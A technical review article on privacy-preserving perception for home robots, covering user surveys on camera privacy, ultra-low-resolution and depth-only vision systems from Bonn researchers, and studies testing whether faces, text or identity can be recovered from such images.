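The people most likely to need a robot's help are often missing from these studies. The average age was 27 in the Bonn survey, 33 among those who rated the 12 assistants, and 32 in the party experiment. *I still need my privacy* (Reinhardt, Khurana and Hernández Acosta, 2021) surveyed 1,090 German-speaking older adults about mobile assistant robots. Women and people who did not own a robot tended to express more concern. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether owners had become used to their robots or worried people had avoided buying one.

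There is some evidence that people get used to a robot. In the party experiment, participants were less worried about the operator disturbing their belongings the second time they went through the videos. Rueben and colleagues suggest that they had lowered their guard, but also that the scenario may have begun to feel less real. Neither explanation would mean that the robot had become safer. A relaxed answer also doesn't always mean approval. Some interviewees disliked data collection but had resigned themselves to it as a condition of dealing with technology companies.

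Still pictures and written descriptions leave out much of what living with a robot is like. A participant looking at one blurred face does not experience a machine coming into the bedroom every morning, or the relief of not having to vacuum. Windl and colleagues acknowledge that people might give up some privacy once they have experienced the convenience.

Studies of whether privacy worries put people off using robots have had mixed results. *Do Privacy Concerns about Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* reports an experiment in which participants read about a fictional robot whose invasiveness the researchers varied. Privacy concerns reduced their intention to use it. An earlier survey by the same researchers found a "robot privacy paradox", in which people's stated worries did not reduce their intention to use robots. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a particular design can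 put people off, because it made the risk concrete, but both studies measured intentions rather than purchases.

In *Astro, I'm Home!*, Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed people online a video of Amazon's camera-equipped home robot and analysed 198 responses. Usefulness, enjoyment, other people's opinions, ease of use and trust best predicted whether viewers intended to use it. The researchers did not test privacy concern as a separate predictor, so the study cannot show that it is unimportant. The result for trust may partly reflect privacy concern.

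In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, 76 people compared pictures of humanoids and special-purpose robots for eight household tasks. They mostly preferred the special-purpose robots, and their worries about humanoids included space, safety and privacy. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reported on a reader poll about 1X's Neo learning from data in the home, which had drawn 870 responses. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. Another 340 called the data use awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy with the training. The respondents chose to take part, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

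Sales figures alone would not reveal people's privacy preferences either. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) reports that, of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed, 65 per cent were interested in an advanced home robot, but 68 per cent would not pay more than $5,000. Someone who does not buy a $20,000 humanoid may simply find it too expensive. A better test would be to offer the same robot at the same price with different camera settings and observe which settings people kept.

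### Feeling protected and being protected

Participants in these studies usually judged privacy by eye, but an attacker can use software. In a later study by Huang and colleagues, 149 people accepted less detail as the robot came closer. The study also tested software by giving images from ten robot drives to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images in text. Participants in the first survey had most often considered a resolution of 32×32 pixels acceptable. In images at that resolution taken 30 to 45 centimetres from a private item, the model reported private information 90 per cent of the time and recognizable private information 60 per cent of the time. Ten drives are a small sample, and a yes from the model does not prove that it could name the person or read the card number. But the test shows that a picture can look safe to many people and still contain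 something that software detects.

A resolution low enough to obscure a face at one distance may not obscure it closer up. In an image 32 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a face is about four pixels wide from 1 metre away and about 13 from 35 centimetres. The work on facial expressions in three-dimensional data showed that depth images, which two-thirds of the participants trusted, can also reveal more than they seem to.

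People also cannot tell from a finished image whether the camera captured little detail in the first place, which is what most participants in the Bonn survey wanted. For example, software shrank the GreetingBot Mini's sharp frames to 16×16 pictures, and people could not have known this from the pictures alone.

Signals that a camera is off can mislead in a similar way. Windl and colleagues had 1,720 people rate 86 ways for a robot to show that a camera, microphone or internet connection was inactive, with about 20 ratings for each. A physical cover over the camera scored highest for privacy. People in the researchers' focus groups said that a light is only as trustworthy as the company that controls it. Faulty or malicious software can indeed turn off a light while the camera records, but a closed, opaque cover blocks the camera's view regardless of the software. However, a robot that navigates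 by camera cannot drive with the cover closed.

A robot's shape and behaviour can also mislead people. Windl and colleagues cite interviews in which people assumed that a human-shaped robot could not see behind its back. Levinson and colleagues warn that a robot's social behaviour could give children in particular a false sense of security.

A household may also mistakenly worry more about a robot with a visible camera that deletes every frame after finding the floor than about one that scans with a laser and uploads a detailed floor plan. Only a few of the people in Bell and colleagues' interviews worried about what a company could infer from their data, and none mentioned that an AI model trained on it might memorize private details and reveal them to someone else.

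## Recording only a few pixels

At three bytes per pixel, a 384×384 colour frame takes up 442,368 bytes and a 16×16 frame takes up 768. Each pixel of the small frame covers the same area as 576 pixels of the large one. Engineers call such small frames ultra-low-resolution (ULR) images. A camera whose sensor captures only ULR images would never hold a readable image of a letter or message, even briefly, and most participants in the Bonn survey preferred this kind of camera.

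A small file is not necessarily private, though. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed photographs of faces to 512 bytes, two-thirds of what a 16×16 frame holds. Face-recognition software missed only 1.83 per cent of true matches in a set of controlled portraits, at a setting that let through one false match in 10,000. Their program starts from a sharp photograph cropped to the face and uses its bytes for the details that tell people apart, whereas a 16×16 camera spreads its bytes evenly over the whole room. With a 60-degree lens, a face is about two pixels wide from 1 metre away and six from 37 centimetres.

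### Origins

Ryoo, Rothrock and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution*, wanted a robot to recognize what people were doing from video of only 16×12 pixels. Moving the camera by a fraction of a pixel can change such a small picture a great deal, because the edge of an arm or a cup falls in a different pixel, so software trained on one shrunken copy of a video may fail on another copy of the same scene. They therefore made many low-resolution copies of each sharp training video, shifting, scaling or rotating each one slightly differently, and selected the changes that most helped the software learn. Their evidence for privacy was that they could not distinguish the faces when they looked at the shrunken videos.

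*Privacy-Preserving Robot Vision with Anonymized Faces by Extreme Low Resolution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a camera system that detects faces in a very coarse image and then raises the resolution everywhere else. Faces stay at 15×15 pixels, while the background becomes sharp enough for the robot to run ORB-SLAM2, a standard SLAM program that needs fine texture.

Huang and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for 16×16 images, but the two sizes are not comparable, because Kim and colleagues left 15×15 pixels on each face, while a 16×16 image covers the entire view. Their method keeps sharp faces out of the robot's memory only if the detector finds every face, since the camera would sharpen any it missed. Even when a face is detected, the person might still be recognizable from the 225 pixels that remain.

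### From 256 pixels to a labelled room

The Bonn system uses two neural networks in a row. The first, a super-resolution network, enlarges the 16×16 frame to 384×384. It produces 147,456 pixels from 256, so most of the detail is a guess based on the photographs it was trained on. The second, a segmentation network called DeepLabV3+, labels the enlarged picture. The robot needs only the class labels, and the software does not save the enlarged picture.

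Huang and colleagues trained the system on 9,000 indoor photographs from SUN RGB-D, a public collection with a class label for each pixel. They shrank each photograph to 16×16, ran it through both networks, and adjusted the networks to reduce a total error, or loss:

L = (1 − α)·(λ₁·L₂ + λ₂·L_fea + λ₃·L_adv) + α·L_ce

The first three terms score the enlarged picture, and the last scores the labels. L₂ is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the enlarged picture and the original photograph. On its own, it favours blurry pictures, because averaging all the plausible answers keeps the error low.

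L_fea, the feature loss, compares more abstract descriptions of the two pictures. RADIO, a large vision model that other researchers had already trained, produces these descriptions as lists of numbers. The loss adds up the differences between the two pictures' lists, then adds a penalty for any angle between the lists when they are treated as vectors. A brown smear in place of a chair might score well on L₂ but badly on L_fea.

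L_ce, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the segmentation network gave to the correct class. If a pixel shows a sofa and the network gave "sofa" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

L_adv comes from a third network, the discriminator. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator learns to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. This rewards realism, whether or not the picture helps with labelling. The Bonn discriminator also receives each picture's label map. A real example pairs a photograph with its correct labels, and a generated one pairs an enlarged picture with the predicted labels. The discriminator can then easily reject a realistic sofa labelled "table", so the super-resolution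 network has to produce pictures that the segmentation network can label correctly.

The researchers set α to 0.3, λ₁ to 0.5, and λ₂ and λ₃ to 0.01. They first trained the super-resolution network alone, because training both together from the start was unstable. The discriminator and RADIO are needed only during training, so they do not slow the robot down.

### Why training both networks at once can backfire

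A simpler method is to add the picture loss and the label loss without a special discriminator. Huang and colleagues compared this with several other approaches, using three segmentation networks. The table gives the mIoU on 667 test images, all at 16×16.

| What the researchers trained for tiny images | SAM | DFormer | DeepLabV3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without super-resolution | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
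| Nothing, with ready-made super-resolution | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| Super-resolution network only | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.164 |
| Segmentation network only | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.258 |
| Both, with simple joint training | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| Both, with the Bonn method | – | – | 0.310 |

For SAM and DFormer, training both networks in the simple way gave worse results than training only the segmentation network. For DeepLabV3+, the network in the final system, the two scores were practically the same.

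The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. A huge number of different sharp pictures could produce the same 16×16 frame. Rewarding realism pushes the super-resolution network to invent crisp texture and edges, possibly in the wrong places, which the segmentation network then treats as real. By one standard statistical measure, simple joint training produced the pictures most similar to real photographs, but its labels were worse than those of DFormer, which worked from blurrier pictures.

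The pictures from the Bonn method look less natural because they exaggerate the colour differences between classes, which average 0.325 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.252 in the original photographs. Contrast alone was not enough, since training only the super-resolution network gave more contrast (0.343) but an mIoU of just 0.164. The mIoU rose to 0.246 when the researchers passed the same pictures to the segmentation network from their own system, so much of the benefit comes from the two networks adapting to each other.

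Without the new discriminator, the system's score fell from 0.310 to 0.282, and without RADIO it fell to 0.302. Changing α, which sets the balance between the goals, from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the score to 0.268, and changing it to 0.1 reduced it to 0.278.

The best score is about three-quarters of the 0.42 that SAM reached on full-resolution images. The system did about as well on 90 new photographs that the researchers took themselves, scoring 0.318 without further training. Its outlines are poor because colours bleed across the edges of objects, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding a depth sensor to sharpen the outlines.

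### Forty trials with a real robot

The GreetingBot Mini used the labels to follow the floor from one waypoint to the next and look for its target. To find side rooms, the software also fitted a straight line to each edge of the floor and marked a possible branch where the floor extended more than 35 pixels beyond a line. The robot stopped searching when it ran out of waypoints.

The robot searched for a sofa, a chair, a table and a painting. With each method, it searched for each target five times from a corridor and five times from inside a room, for a total of 40 trials. Using 16×16 images, it succeeded in 34 trials (85 per cent) with the Bonn method, 26 with the best alternative (DFormer with only the segmentation network trained) and 25 with simple joint training. Using full-resolution images and SAM, it succeeded in 37 (92.5 per cent).

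The gap between tiny and full-resolution images was therefore three trials. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The trials are also too few to rule out a much bigger difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 34 successes in 40 trials is about 71 to 93 per cent. The eight-trial lead over the best alternative is stronger evidence, but chance would still produce one that large about 7 per cent of the time. These calculations treat the trials as independent, although the robot used only eight combinations of target and starting point and repeated each one.

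The weaker systems often failed because they labelled the target correctly in one frame and lost it in the next. A robot that approaches in small steps needs consistent labels, which an average score over unrelated photographs does not measure. The labels also determined success, since a trial counted as successful once the pixels labelled as the target filled enough of the image. Huang and colleagues did not report on collisions or near misses, so the trials show that the robot could find furniture but not how safely it drove there.

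### Asking a model whether a picture is private

To test privacy, the researchers collected 130 indoor images, each showing a face, a debit card, a passport or a private chat. They gave these to a vision-language model that *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024) had fine-tuned on example conversations about private images. Their measure, P-non, is the share of images for which the model answers "no" when asked about private information.

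The first prompt was only about whether the image contained private information. At 16×16, the model's answer was no for 62 of the 130 images, a P-non of 0.48. The second prompt also covered whether the information was readable, and the answer was then no for all 130, a P-non of 1.00.

The images were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prompt. A pale rectangle on a table can suggest a bank card, and under the first prompt that counts as a leak even if nobody could make out a digit. Under the second, only legible content counts. For a card or a chat, legibility is closer to what the owner cares about. At 30 centimetres, each pixel of a 16×16 frame covers about 2 centimetres, so all the digits on a card run together in three or four pixels. But it is not clear what "readable" means for a face, since an attacker only has to match it to a person.

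The model's answers were also inconsistent. With the first prompt, it flagged private information in 27 of the 43 face images at 16×16 and in 34 of them at 8×8. Shrinking a picture cannot add private detail, so some of these answers must have been guesses. With the second prompt, its answer was no for 35 of the 130 images even at full resolution. Some of those images may have been illegible, but if the model misses readable content in sharp pictures, its failure to find any in tiny ones is weak evidence that they contain none.

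Even taken at face value, zero positive answers in 130 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent. Huang and colleagues use P-non to compare resolutions and do not claim a formal guarantee. It does change clearly between 32×32, where the model still found readable information in a third of the images, and 16×16.

### Can software bring the detail back?

The Bonn system itself enlarges each frame to 384×384. To test whether this restores private detail that the small frame left out, the researchers showed the enlarged pictures to the same vision-language model. P-non with the readability prompt stayed at 1.00 for pictures that started at 16×16. It fell from 0.66 to 0.49 for those that started at 32×32, so the model judged more of them readable after enlargement.

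Researchers disagree about whether pixelated images are private in general. Panek, Beliansky and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, classify pixelation as not privacy-preserving because super-resolution and other techniques can recover the original. They cite earlier work for this and did not test it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, tried to reconstruct pixelated handwritten digits by searching for a sharp image that would give the same blocks. The search failed because far too many images fit. Software that reads normal digits got 23.5 per cent right on images of 4×4 blocks before the attempted reconstruction and 23.4 per cent afterwards.

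The same study shows why this is not enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained software directly on labelled examples of pixelated digits, and it identified 84 per cent of digits correctly at 4×4 without reconstructing the original images. For photographs of house numbers, which vary more, the figure was 55 per cent. Pixelation had removed the details of the original digit, but the blocks still contained enough information to choose among ten possibilities.

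Faces seem to work in a similar way. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) searched a gallery of about 157,000 pictures for matches to small faces from surveillance images. A strong recognition network ranked the right person first 71 per cent of the time when the researchers only enlarged the faces to its input size. Adding a super-resolution network made the pictures look better but cut the success rate to 52 per cent, or 64 per cent after further training. The Bonn test is therefore fairly good evidence against the objection about reconstruction, at least for that network, but people can still be identifiable in pictures that a network cannot reconstruct.

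### Attackers trained on tiny faces

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) directly tested whether a neural network can recognize people in obscured pictures. The attacker has ordinary photographs of everyone who might appear, for example from a social network, and knows how the system obscures faces. The attacker obscures these photographs in the same way and trains the network to identify the person in each one. The network then identifies people in new obscured pictures.

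The table shows their results for pixelated faces and one result from *Low-Resolution Object Recognition with Cross-Resolution Relational Contrastive Distillation* (2024), which trained a network for 16×16 pictures to imitate another trained on sharp faces. The last column gives the distance at which a face would be the same number of pixels wide in a 16×16 frame from a 60-degree lens.

| Study | Size of the face picture | People to choose from | Correct | Guessing | Equivalent distance |
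|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McPherson and colleagues | About 6×7 pixels | 40 | 96% | 2.5% | 37 cm |
| McPherson and colleagues | 14×14 pixels | 530 | 58% | 0.2% | 16 cm |
| *Low-Resolution Object Recognition* | 16×16 pixels | 180 | 97% | 0.6% | 14 cm |

These results are a serious problem for Kim and colleagues' camera, which leaves 15×15 pixels on every face at any distance. They are less of a problem for a 16×16 frame of a whole room, because a robot would rarely come within 16 centimetres of someone's face. The first row is the exception, because the GreetingBot Mini stopped 30 to 45 centimetres from private items when it collected test images, and a face at that distance would be five to seven pixels wide. However, that row is based on only 80 test pictures from a collection with ten photographs of each person, and faces that a robot passes in a dim hallway would vary far more.

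Human judgement is a poor guide to whether low-resolution images hide identity. In *Peepers & Pixels* (King, 2025), people matched faces with 50.7 per cent accuracy when the pupils were 10 pixels apart and 35.9 per cent when they were 5 pixels apart, no better than chance, although they remained fairly confident. Software did well in the studies above on faces of similar size or smaller. Ryoo and colleagues could not distinguish anyone in their 16×12 videos, but that rules out only identification by a human viewer, not by software.

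However, Luevano and colleagues also found that all their networks missed more than 90 per cent of true matches when faces were shrunk to 14 or 7 pixels across. Their software accepted a match only if its similarity score was above a fixed threshold. An attacker needs such a threshold to search for a stranger who may not be in the database, but one who already knows who lives in the house only needs to pick the highest of a few scores.

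Their study also found that methods that work on artificially shrunken faces may not work on faces that were small when the camera recorded them, because those images are also affected by blur, noise and compression. The training setting that gave the best results on shrunken faces gave the worst on naturally small ones. In the 2024 study in the table, the right person likewise ranked first only 35 per cent of the time on real surveillance faces. Attack results on shrunken photographs may therefore exaggerate the risk from a true 16×16 sensor. They are a fair comparison for the GreetingBot Mini, because its small images were also artificially shrunk.

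### Telling four residents apart

Identifying one of *N* equally likely people takes log₂ *N* bits of information, which is about 33 bits for the world's population and 2 bits for four residents. A 16×16 frame holds 6,144 bits. Most of them depend on the walls, furniture and lighting, but to identify one of the four residents, an attacker needs only two bits that reliably depend on who is there.

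Those bits can come from features other than the face. In a family, height alone may distinguish a parent from a toddler, and hair colour or a favourite red jumper may distinguish one parent from the other. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) replaced each person in a sample of 50 videos with a computer-generated one doing the same thing. A face-recognition program then found the right video only 4.9 per cent of the time, but a program that analyses gait still found it 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. These programs worked with far more than 16×16 pixels, so the figures do not apply directly to a ULR robot, but they show that a test limited to faces can miss much of what identifies a person.

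An attacker without labelled photographs of the residents could still compare a month of a robot's images with one another and group those that seem to show the same person. In *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024), blurring gave roughly 20 to 26 per cent less protection against re-identification when the attacker compared blurred images with other blurred images. Once the images are grouped, a single clue, such as who leaves at seven each morning, can identify the person in each group.

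Huang and colleagues did not train an attacker on pictures of a known household, so we don't know how often such an attacker would succeed at 16×16 pixels. Measuring this would not be difficult. A robot could film several volunteers in the same rooms over a few weeks, in different clothes, and researchers could test whether a network trained on the early footage recognizes them in the later footage. They would also need to vary the distance, since a person across the room covers only a few pixels.

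### Many frames instead of one

The privacy tests on the Bonn system looked at one image at a time, but a robot records a sequence. When it moves slightly, the edges of objects fall differently across the pixels, and each frame contains information that the last one did not. Ryoo and colleagues describe each low-resolution frame *Y* as the result of several steps applied to the same sharp image *X*:

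Yₖ = Dₖ·Hₖ·Fₖ·X + Vₖ

Here F is the camera's movement, H is blur, D is the reduction in size, V is noise, and *k* is the frame number. Super-resolution from video estimates *X* from several frames. If the movements are known and there is no noise, the minimum number of frames is the number of pixels in *X* divided by the number in each frame. With 16×16 frames, a 32×32 image requires at least four frames, and a 384×384 image requires at least 576.

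In practice, an attacker would need many more frames. The attacker would not know the movements exactly, people move, and the camera rounds each colour to one of 256 levels, which erases faint differences. Ryoo and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, meaning the frames do not determine a single answer. But an attacker would not need the full image. The vision-language model found readable private information in a third of the 32×32 images, and four well-placed frames could in principle contain that much detail.

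The robot's routine helps such an attacker because, with a 60-degree lens, neighbouring pictures in the ten-picture turn overlap by 24 degrees, and the robot takes more pictures as it approaches its target. McPherson and colleagues report that Cavedon and colleagues used frame-to-frame changes in the blocks of pixelated video to reconstruct images in which people could identify objects. McPherson's group also mentions a study in which people recognized celebrities more often in obscured film clips than in still pictures. Neither study used 16×16 frames of a whole room, so the size of the risk for a ULR robot is still unknown.

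Recording fewer frames would reduce the privacy risk. A robot could delete each frame as soon as it had the labels, leaving an intruder only the frames captured during the break-in. Memory that holds only one frame at a time would be better still, although an intruder who controls the robot could copy the frames as they arrive.

### A camera that does not exist yet

The GreetingBot Mini captured full-resolution frames and shrank them in software, so the experiments show what a robot could do with a ULR sensor but do not demonstrate privacy protection at the moment of capture. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test real ULR hardware.

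Such a sensor might also make navigation harder. The networks learned from cleanly shrunken photographs, and a real sensor would add noise, blur and colour errors. The face-recognition results suggest that software tuned to shrunken images can do badly on images recorded at low resolution, and segmentation software could have the same problem. But a sensor with a few large pixels can collect more light in each one, which might help in a dark corridor.

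A robot with only a 16×16 camera could not read the label on a medicine bottle or show its owner a clear picture of the cat. To offer these features, a maker would have to add a second, sharper camera or use one whose resolution can change with the task or the distance. Either way, the robot would again carry a sensor that could read private documents.

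## Using depth in place of colour

A depth sensor can supply the sharp outlines that a 16×16 colour image lacks, but it cannot capture the text on a page, because ink has almost no thickness. Many robots already carry one to avoid obstacles. Researchers at the University of Bonn have used depth to recognize furniture, with little or no colour. How well this protects people depends partly on how the sensor measures distance.

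### How a sensor measures distance

A stereo sensor has two cameras side by side. A chair leg appears at a slightly different position in each image, and this shift grows as the object gets nearer. If the focal length is *f* pixels, the cameras are a distance *B* apart and the shift is *s* pixels, the object's distance is

z = f·B / s

In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, *f* is about 554. With cameras 5 centimetres apart, an object shifts by 28 pixels at 1 metre and by 9 pixels at 3 metres. A quarter-pixel error in the shift changes the estimated distance by 9 millimetres at 1 metre and by 8 centimetres at 3 metres. A blank wall has no detail to match between the two images, so many stereo sensors also project infrared dots onto the scene.

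A structured-light sensor replaces one of the cameras with a projector that casts a known infrared pattern. Software calculates distance from how far each part of the pattern has shifted in the remaining camera's image. A time-of-flight sensor emits light and measures the time *t* it takes to return. Because the light travels both ways, the distance is *c*·*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, and each centimetre of distance adds 67 picoseconds to the delay. Many time-of-flight cameras emit light that pulses at a fixed frequency and infer the delay from the phase of the returning wave. A lidar scanner measures distance with laser beams and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points.

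Stereo and structured-light sensors must record an ordinary-looking infrared or greyscale image to calculate distances. A time-of-flight camera also measures how much light returns to each pixel, which gives a similar picture. Lidar points also come with a brightness value, as *LiDAR for Crowd Management* (2026) describes. People can recognize faces in infrared images, and they can often read printed pages, since toner absorbs infrared. Phone screens usually look blank in infrared because they emit little of it, but many stereo sensors also let in visible light and may capture what is on the screen.

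*MMGait* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several sensors for recognizing people as they walk. Software picked the right person out of 525 in 99.7 per cent of cases with infrared video, the same rate as with colour video.

Depth sensing protects privacy at the point of capture only if the sensor calculates distances on its own chip and discards the infrared images. If the robot's main computer does the calculation, an intruder who controls that computer can copy recognizable infrared images. Many depth cameras also have a colour camera in the same housing, and often only software keeps it switched off.

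Depth sensors often give wrong distances, or none at all, for glass, mirrors and shiny black surfaces. They can also miss a 5-millimetre charging cable, because it is thinner than the 9-millimetre error at 1 metre. The same imprecision helps to hide the raised digits on a bank card, which are about half a millimetre high, because a quarter-pixel error is 1.4 millimetres even at 40 centimetres.

### A map built without colour

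In July 2026, the Bonn researchers Huang, Pan and Bennewitz published *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications*, which describes a method for labelling a three-dimensional map of a room using depth alone. They wanted users to be able to name any kind of object, not just one from a fixed list.

The researchers tested the method on public collections of scanned rooms. Colour images may have helped to build the original maps, for example by showing where the camera was. Deleting the colours afterwards would leave a map that a robot without a colour camera might not have been able to build. They therefore rebuilt the rooms from the depth images. Their software aligns each new image with the model built so far, then aligns larger pieces of the map and corrects the camera's whole path. The result is a mesh, a surface of small triangles whose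 corners are called vertices.

An existing neural network then describes each vertex with a list of numbers. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, produces comparable lists for object names, and each vertex gets the class whose name matches best. Because wording can affect the match, the software averages over several phrases for each class.

The network's labels are less reliable without colour, so the software runs the network on several copies of the map, which it rotates about a vertical axis, resizes or mirrors. These changes don't affect what an object is, so a label that differs between copies is uncertain. The more the predictions for a vertex agree, the higher its reliability weight, *w*. The software also adjusts each class description to the room. For "sofa", it blends the numbers that represent the text with those that represent the vertices it has reliably labelled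 as sofa.

Finally, the software looks for class probabilities *x* that stay close to the network's predictions *y* but vary little between related vertices. It does this by minimizing

E = Σ wᵥ·‖xᵥ − yᵥ‖² + Σ Sᵢⱼ·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over all vertices and the second over linked pairs, with *S* as the strength of each link. Some links join nearby vertices, and others join vertices with similar features according to DINO, an image-analysis model that receives the depth images in false colours.

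Suppose the software is choosing between "chair" and "table" for one vertex. The network gives "chair" a probability of 0.4. The vertex has one linked neighbour, whose probability of "chair" is fixed at 0.9, and the link has a strength of 0.2. If the vertex has a weight of 1, its new probability is (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 1.2, or 0.48, and its label remains "table". If its weight is 0.1, the new probability is (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.3, or 0.73, and its label changes to "chair". The method can correct an uncertain vertex, but it tends to preserve a mistake that the network repeats in every copy.

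### What the loss of colour costs

On ScanNet, a collection of scanned indoor scenes, the Mosaic3D network had an mIoU of 51.5 per cent with colour and 31.6 per cent without it, using 20 classes. Refinement raised the depth-only score to 36.8 and the colour score to 55.0, so the gap barely narrowed. Huang and colleagues removed the colour by setting every colour value to zero, so some of the loss may come from giving the network input it was not designed for.

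Another network, SAS, works directly on geometry and scored 61.2 per cent after refinement, better than Mosaic3D with colour. It lost this advantage when it had to make finer distinctions among 200 classes, scoring 6.2 per cent after refinement, while Mosaic3D with colour scored 14.3 per cent without refinement. Shape is often enough to distinguish a chair from a table, but a window, a picture and a whiteboard can all be flat rectangles on a wall.

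Another option is to invent the missing colours. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, to generate colour views from a robot's depth images and a text caption. It compares overlapping views during generation and reduces the differences, so that a sofa, for example, stays the same colour from every angle. The generated views were almost as consistent with each other as real photographs of the same rooms.

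Liu and colleagues measured image quality and consistency but did not test privacy. Their generated views follow the real geometry of the home but do not copy its wallpaper or family photographs. ChatGPT-4o wrote the captions from pictures of the depth data alone, so a general-purpose AI model was able to describe the rooms from their shape. A robot that used an online model for this step would have to upload its depth images.

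Invented colours did not help with labelling. When Huang and colleagues labelled colour views generated with this method, the mIoU was only 22.2 per cent. As with enlarged ULR images, the labelling software can process invented details as if they were real.

The researchers also tried depth-only labels in a real room, using a map built in advance. A user could ask for a chair, sofa, desk or door. The software proposed a stopping point 30 centimetres in front of the centre of each separate region with the right label. A stopping point counted as a hit if the robot could stand there and the point was close enough to an object of the requested kind.

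With the original labels from a network called OpenScene3D, 5 of 11 proposed destinations were hits. After refinement, 6 of 8 were, mainly because the software made fewer false detections of doors and desks. These figures don't measure completed journeys or objects found. With so few candidates from a single room, chance could easily explain the improvement.

### Adding 192 colour pixels

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines a 640×480 depth image with a colour image of only 16×12 pixels. Each colour pixel covers the same area as 1,600 depth pixels. Networks that combine colour and depth usually expect images of equal size, so the researchers designed one for this difference in resolution.

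The network first extracts features such as edges and surfaces from the depth image. These features guide another part of the network as it enlarges the colour image to 640×480. At each position, they determine a scale γ and a shift β, which change the colour features *F* to

F′ = F·(1 + γ) + β

This lets the network place a change of colour at the edge of a table instead of spreading it across the floor. The labelling part then uses both the enlarged image and the depth features. The researchers trained the two parts together, as they had with the colour-only ULR system. Labelling takes 0.37 seconds per image.

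The table shows mIoU in per cent. All the networks were trained on ScanNet and tested on SUN RGB-D without further training.

| Input | Network | ScanNet | SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution colour and depth | DFormerV2 | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| 16×12 colour only | Earlier ULR network | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| Depth only | DeepLabV3 | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| Depth and 16×12 colour | DFormerV2, retrained | 50.7 | 25.8 |
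| Depth and 16×12 colour | New network | 72.2 | 41.2 |

Most of the performance comes from depth. Adding the tiny colour image and using the new network raised the score by 3.8 points on ScanNet and 3.5 on SUN RGB-D. The depth-only network was simpler, so some of the gain may come from the new network rather than the colour.

The new network scored one point higher than DFormerV2 with full colour, but the two networks are different, so this lead does not show that 192 pixels are as useful as a sharp photograph. DFormerV2's score fell from 71.2 to 50.7 with 16×12 colour, even after retraining. On unfamiliar SUN RGB-D images, the new network was 9.4 points behind full-resolution colour. That gap is probably the better guide for a home robot, which usually works in rooms that were not in its training data.

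To build a labelled map, the software places each image's features in a three-dimensional grid and combines what different views show about each cell. Another network then uses the surrounding geometry to resolve contradictions. The full system had an mIoU of 72.3 per cent on ScanNet's three-dimensional scenes. PTv3, a network that works directly in three dimensions, scored 77.5 per cent with full colour and 70.0 per cent with the restricted input.

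In a real room containing two chairs, two tables, a sofa and a door, the system found every object except one chair. It proposed seven destinations, of which five were valid. The other two came from fragments it had labelled as tables. As in the earlier ULR work, the researchers had no dedicated low-resolution camera, so for the ScanNet tests they shrank ordinary colour images.

### Trying to recover text and appearance

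Both papers test whether software can recover private information. The researchers collected 80 images, 20 each of credit cards, passports, private chats and faces. The sharp colour versions gave identical results in both papers, so the researchers evidently reused the images.

The text test used the 60 images of cards, passports and chats. In the sharp colour versions, text-recognition software found 384 pieces of text with high confidence, and the researchers confirmed that it had read 331 correctly. It recovered none of the 384 from the depth images, the 16×12 colour images or the enlarged and generated pictures.

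An image generator may draw lines of text on a passport because passports usually have them. To test whether the generator was recovering the real text or inventing it, the researchers compared the true text with the text in two kinds of generated picture. The generator made matched pictures from the depth image of the same document and shuffled pictures from an unrelated image. If it were recovering private text, the text in the matched pictures should be clearly closer to the original than the text in the shuffled ones.

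Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of two pieces of text by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. The similarity was 24.9 per cent for matched pictures and 23.7 per cent for shuffled ones, so nearly all of it was coincidence. With the September system, the figures were 0.48 and 0.39 per cent.

The result for text is convincing partly because depth sensors measure surface shape, which printed letters barely change. But sixty images is a small sample, and finding no readable text in any of them is consistent with readable text appearing in up to about 5 per cent of images.

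The appearance test is much weaker. The researchers showed the 40 passport and face images to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and asked about hair colour, eye colour and whether the person wore glasses. Its accuracy across the three questions averaged 95.0 per cent for sharp colour images and 0.0 per cent for depth images. For pictures generated from depth, it was 12.5 per cent when matched and 13.3 per cent when shuffled.

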